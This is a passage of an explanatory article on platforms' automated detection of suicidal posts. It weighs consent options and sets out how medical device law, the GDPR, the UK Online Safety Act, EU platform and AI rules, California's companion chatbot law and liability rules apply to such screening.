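A platform can reduce this intrusion by sending helpline messages automatically, without anyone reading the post, and keeping human review for cases that might lead to a call to someone else. In those cases, it could hide the author's name until the moderator decides that the post needs a response. The moderator would still need to read the friends' comments, which might reveal who the author is, so the protection would only be partial.

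### Asking in advance

Screening only people who agree to it is the simplest way to answer the complaint about consent, but it would miss many who need help. In the survey by Ford and colleagues, 60% supported using software to detect depression on Facebook so that charities could advertise their services to people who might need them. Only 44% would consent to this for their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable if it were done without their explicit consent. People who had experienced depression were somewhat less willing to consent than those who hadn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

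Suppose users write 1,000 suicidal posts and the classifier finds 85% of those it screens. If it screens everyone, it finds 850. If it screens only the 44% who opt in, it finds about 374. If it screens everyone except 10% who opt out, it finds 765. These figures assume that people who refuse screening are as likely as others to write a suicidal post, but they may be more or less likely. Even so, an opt-out would probably miss far fewer suicidal posts than an opt-in, while still letting people who strongly object refuse. The opt-out should be a visible setting, unlike Radar's, which required users to write to a charity.

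Someone might switch screening off in the middle of a crisis. A platform could let the change take effect after a few days, so that users can still refuse screening but can't turn it off on impulse.

Users could also choose how a platform responds. *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* proposes a model in which alerts go directly to the user, who can opt in to sharing data with mental health professionals. OpenAI's trusted contacts are similar in that the user names the contact in advance. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 46% of respondents said they would like the option to have someone contact them. When she is not in crisis, Dana might choose to allow helpline messages and a call to her sister, but not a visit from the police.

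The hardest question is whether a platform should respect that last choice in an emergency. If Dana were livestreaming an attempt, most people in the survey by Robinson and colleagues would want someone to call for help, and she might be grateful afterwards. But the platform would have little reason to override her choice over twelve ambiguous words posted on a Sunday night, especially if it could ring her sister instead.

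## When does the law treat screening as health care?

Medical device law applies mainly when a company says its software has a medical purpose. A platform that says it sorts posts therefore has far fewer duties under that law than one that says it diagnoses people, even if both run the same classifier. But under European data protection law, a guess about a user's mental health can count as health data whatever the platform calls it.

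### Is the classifier a medical device?

The EU, the UK and the US all ask what the software is for, but their definitions differ.

| | Main law | Purposes that make software a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Medical Device Regulation (2017) | Diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease |
| Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease |
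| US | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Diagnosing disease or other conditions, or preventing, treating or curing disease |

In the EU, a product's intended purpose is the use its maker states on the label, in the instructions, in the clinical evaluation and in advertising. Meta's statement that its algorithms are not meant to diagnose or treat anyone is therefore relevant evidence of their intended purpose.

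Two companies running identical classifiers could face different rules because of how they describe them. If one says its software "finds posts that may need a reply" and the other says its software "detects depression", the second would probably need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a way to monitor problems after launch. EU rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, where an independent body must check it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software goes into the highest class. In the US, the company might need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

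A claim to predict suicide is harder to classify, because suicide is not a disease. A company could argue that it predicts an act, which may have nothing to do with illness. A regulator could reply that suicidal thoughts are often a symptom of depression and that clinicians treat them. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the company sells its software to hospitals than if it uses the software to decide which posts moderators review first.

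Under FDA rules, a product's design and the way a company distributes it can also be evidence of its intended use, so a disclaimer does not settle the question by itself. If a company told hospitals that its flags would help them choose patients for treatment, a small-print denial of any medical purpose would not be convincing.

American law exempts some software that advises health care professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its advice themselves. Facebook's moderators are not acting as health care professionals, so if Facebook made medical claims about its screening, having a moderator read every flag would not by itself qualify it for this exemption.

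### Is a flag health data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. Health data is one of several "special categories" that organisations may not use unless an exception applies.

Dana never wrote that she was ill, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories of data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of a person's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation and so count as sensitive data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

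None of these cases concerned suicide flags. A platform could still argue that a flag describes only the text of a post, but that argument is weak once the platform links the flag to Dana's account and asks a moderator whether she needs help. If the flag counts as health data, the platform needs an exception.

| Exception | Would it cover screening Dana's post? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only if she had agreed to this particular use |
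| Information she clearly made public | Probably not, if she wrote for her friends |
| Protecting the life of someone unable to consent | Perhaps in one emergency, but not for scanning everyone |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards |
| Health care | Only under someone bound by professional secrecy |

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A helpline message probably has no such effect, but a police visit could. Having a moderator review the flag does not always avoid this restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if moderators approved nearly every flag without reading the post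 properly, a court might treat the software's score as the decision.

The UK has since loosened its version of this rule but still restricts significant automated decisions that use health data. A decision counts as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, and a moderator with ten seconds per post might struggle to show that they were.

### Why Facebook left out the EU

Rosen's announcement gave no reason for the EU's exclusion, but AFP attributed it to data privacy law, as did Black (2017) in *Facebook and the Intertwining of Mental Health, AI, and Social Media*. Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) go further in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, writing that the EU banned the system, mainly because the GDPR requires specific consent for sensitive data.

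Facebook itself chose not to screen posts for suicide risk in the EU, six months before the GDPR took effect, so "banned" is too strong a word. However, an older EU directive already restricted the use of health data. The legal risk was real because Facebook had not asked its users for specific consent and none of the other exceptions clearly fits.

In November 2020, Instagram began using software in Europe to find posts about suicide and self-harm so that it could hide or remove them. It cited the GDPR as its reason for not sending those posts to reviewers who could contact the emergency services. Deciding whether to send help requires a judgement about the person who wrote the post, not only about the text, so data protection law may have made it easier for the company to hide a suicidal post than to ask whether its author was safe.

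American law leaves more room for screening. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and similar organisations, but Celedonia and colleagues explain that it generally does not cover social platforms. But laws in Washington and Connecticut protect conclusions that an algorithm draws about someone's mental state, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article from the Future of Privacy Forum.

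### What must platforms look for?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with posts that illegally encourage or assist suicide. They must also protect children from legal posts that encourage suicide or give instructions for it. Dana's post doesn't encourage suicide, assist it or give instructions for it. These duties protect the people who read posts, and a platform can fulfil them without finding out whether a post's author is in danger.

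The rules come closest to offering help when children search for suicide. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, includes showing them crisis information among the measures listed in *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some larger platforms should look for software to detect several kinds of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide, and use it if it was good enough. On 16 November 2026, it decided to recommend software in its new code for finding previously unidentified child abuse images, but not for detecting encouragement of suicide. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for child abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology for more kinds of harm, according to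 a minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026).

The wider package would affect suicide content in one way, by requiring platforms to keep suspected suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommended posts while they assess it. Parliament has 40 days to object, and Martin expects the rules to take effect in February 2027.

Ofcom's draft guidance on detection software set no single accuracy figure and told platforms to balance missed content against false alarms. In *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) objected that this was too vague because users should be able to predict whether a platform will block what they write. He also argued that software that sees only a post often lacks the facts that make it legal or illegal. A post saying "you should do it" might be bullying, or might be encouraging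 a friend to ring a counsellor. Smith's objection is strongest where software removes posts without review and matters less where it only brings them to a moderator.

Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* gives more specific advice on human review, but for software that matches intimate images. It advises platforms to assign reviewers according to recorded evidence of how well the software performs, and to adjust those assignments as they learn about its errors. The guidance does not apply to suicide flags, though the same approach would suit them.

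So far, Ofcom has used its powers over suicide content against a suicide forum that may have put its readers at risk. In March 2026, it provisionally found that the forum's provider had failed in several duties, including assessing the risk of illegal content and removing it quickly, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* (2026).

### The EU's rules on platforms and AI

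Unlike UK law, the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what people post. Platforms may still search posts voluntarily, as long as they comply with the GDPR. A platform that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life must tell the authorities. Having suicidal thoughts is not a crime, so this duty would not cover Dana's post.

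Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks that their services pose to people's physical and mental wellbeing. This could give a platform a reason to improve its response to suicidal posts, but the Act does not require it to screen for them. Platforms that use automated moderation must also publish information about its accuracy and error rate.

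The EU AI Act has a list of high-risk uses that includes software for three emergency tasks:

- evaluating and classifying emergency calls
- dispatching police, fire or medical services, or setting their priorities
- sorting patients in emergency health care

Facebook's system, as described in 2018, probably does none of these. Dana's post is not an emergency call, she is not a patient, and the software ranks posts for moderators to read and does not direct ambulances. But if a platform sent flags directly to the police, ranked by urgency, and they used the ranking to decide whom to visit first, the second entry could well apply.

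High-risk systems must have risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight. These duties do not yet apply to uses on the list, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act's emotion-recognition rules are also unlikely to cover the screening of Dana's post. They concern systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and ordinary text is not biometric data.

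### California's rule for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 comes closest to requiring platforms to measure suicidal thoughts. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. The law's text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

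The law excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business tasks, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. It does not cover ordinary posts like Dana's. It is less clear whether the law covers general chatbots. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products sold as companions, such as Replika. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it, and many people use general chatbots for company.

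Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the procedure. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users.

The most demanding requirement is that an operator "shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The law does not define any of these terms. The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, so it could apply to detection in every conversation or only to what operators report.

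According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular independent audits. The final law requires neither. Instead, operators report how many referrals they made, which is a poor measure of accuracy. Two companies could each report 10,000 referrals even if one had missed 100 suicidal users and the other 5,000.

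Hanson knows of no widely validated way to predict suicidal intent at scale outside clinical settings. In one test, a chatbot treated a vague remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. But Hanson's standard may be too high, because California requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, not to predict suicide. A company could reasonably call its method evidence-based if it had tested it against clinicians' interviews and published the errors, even if there were many.

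Krishnan and colleagues see the law as a reason to replace yes-or-no flags with clinical levels of severity. The law's text doesn't go that far, since it requires a referral for every user who expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not they have a plan. But the word "measuring" does favour established clinical scales, and a company worried about lawsuits may choose the C-SSRS because it is easier to defend in court than a scale the company made itself. Unlike a classifier reading Dana's post, a chatbot can also ask the scale's questions.

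A chatbot that asks users questions from a clinical scale could bring the company closer to being covered by other laws. If the company advertises that its chatbot "measures suicidal ideation with a clinical scale", a regulator might see a medical purpose. Using the scale only to decide when to show a helpline number would be easier to defend as ordinary safety work. Either way, users' answers would be much more sensitive than a score for a single post, and the company would need a good reason to keep them.

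Other states are passing similar laws. Hanson counts nearly a dozen that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal or self-harm content and refer users to help. Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon's law also covers intent to self-harm, which may force companies to infer more about their users.

### What a platform risks by flagging and not acting

American law generally does not require people to rescue strangers. But someone who starts to help can be liable for helping carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or if others relied on the help. Suppose Facebook told Dana's friends that a trained team was looking after her, so her friends stopped trying to reach her. If the team then ignored her post, Facebook would be in a weaker legal position than if it had promised nothing.

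English courts have applied a similar idea to ambulances. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable for arriving late without a good reason after accepting an emergency call. The patient's doctor had relied on the ambulance coming and would otherwise have had her driven to hospital. A silent flag is different because nobody outside the company knows about it or relies on it.

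France goes further and makes it a crime to deliberately fail to help someone in danger when helping carries no risk. This law would matter more to a moderator who recognised an emergency and ignored it than to a company whose classifier missed one.

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives platforms strong protection, generally stopping courts from treating them as the publisher of what users write. That protection may not cover chatbots, because the company's own software writes the replies. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company had failed to intervene. OpenAI denies causing his death. A flag may therefore become evidence that a company knew about a danger, even though it is weak evidence of what the user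 was about to do.

California's chatbot law creates a more direct risk for operators by letting people sue over injuries caused by a violation. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. For example, a court could award at least $3,000 if an operator failed to give an injured user three required referrals. Missing a suicidal message would not automatically be a violation, because the operator could argue that its method was reasonable and evidence-based.

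New EU product liability rules will also cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and will allow claims for medically recognised psychological harm. They should apply more easily to a chatbot that a company supplies to users than to a classifier it keeps for its own moderators.

Celedonia and colleagues propose that regulators make platforms "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality similar to a doctor's. A platform would then have to handle flags competently and could not use them to sell advertisements. The proposal, which is not current law, would make it harder for a company to screen people while denying responsibility for what it found.

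### What it risks by acting on a wrong flag

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act gives platforms some protection when they call for help. It lets a provider disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. A moderator who had read Dana's post and her friends' alarmed comments might have grounds for that belief, but a score of 0.83 on its own would be much weaker support.

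If police visited Dana by mistake, she could try to sue the company for negligence or invasion of privacy. She would have to show that the company acted wrongly and that this caused her harm, which would be difficult if the officers made their own decisions during the visit. An American platform probably risks less by mistakenly calling the police in good faith than by ignoring an emergency, which may encourage it to call too often.

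In the EU, the flag itself could make the platform liable before anyone called the police. If the platform had no valid exception for using health data, Dana could seek compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss, but she would have to show actual harm. Regulators can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On either continent, a moderator's brief note on why Dana's post did or did not look like an emergency could be important evidence of what the moderator knew at the time.
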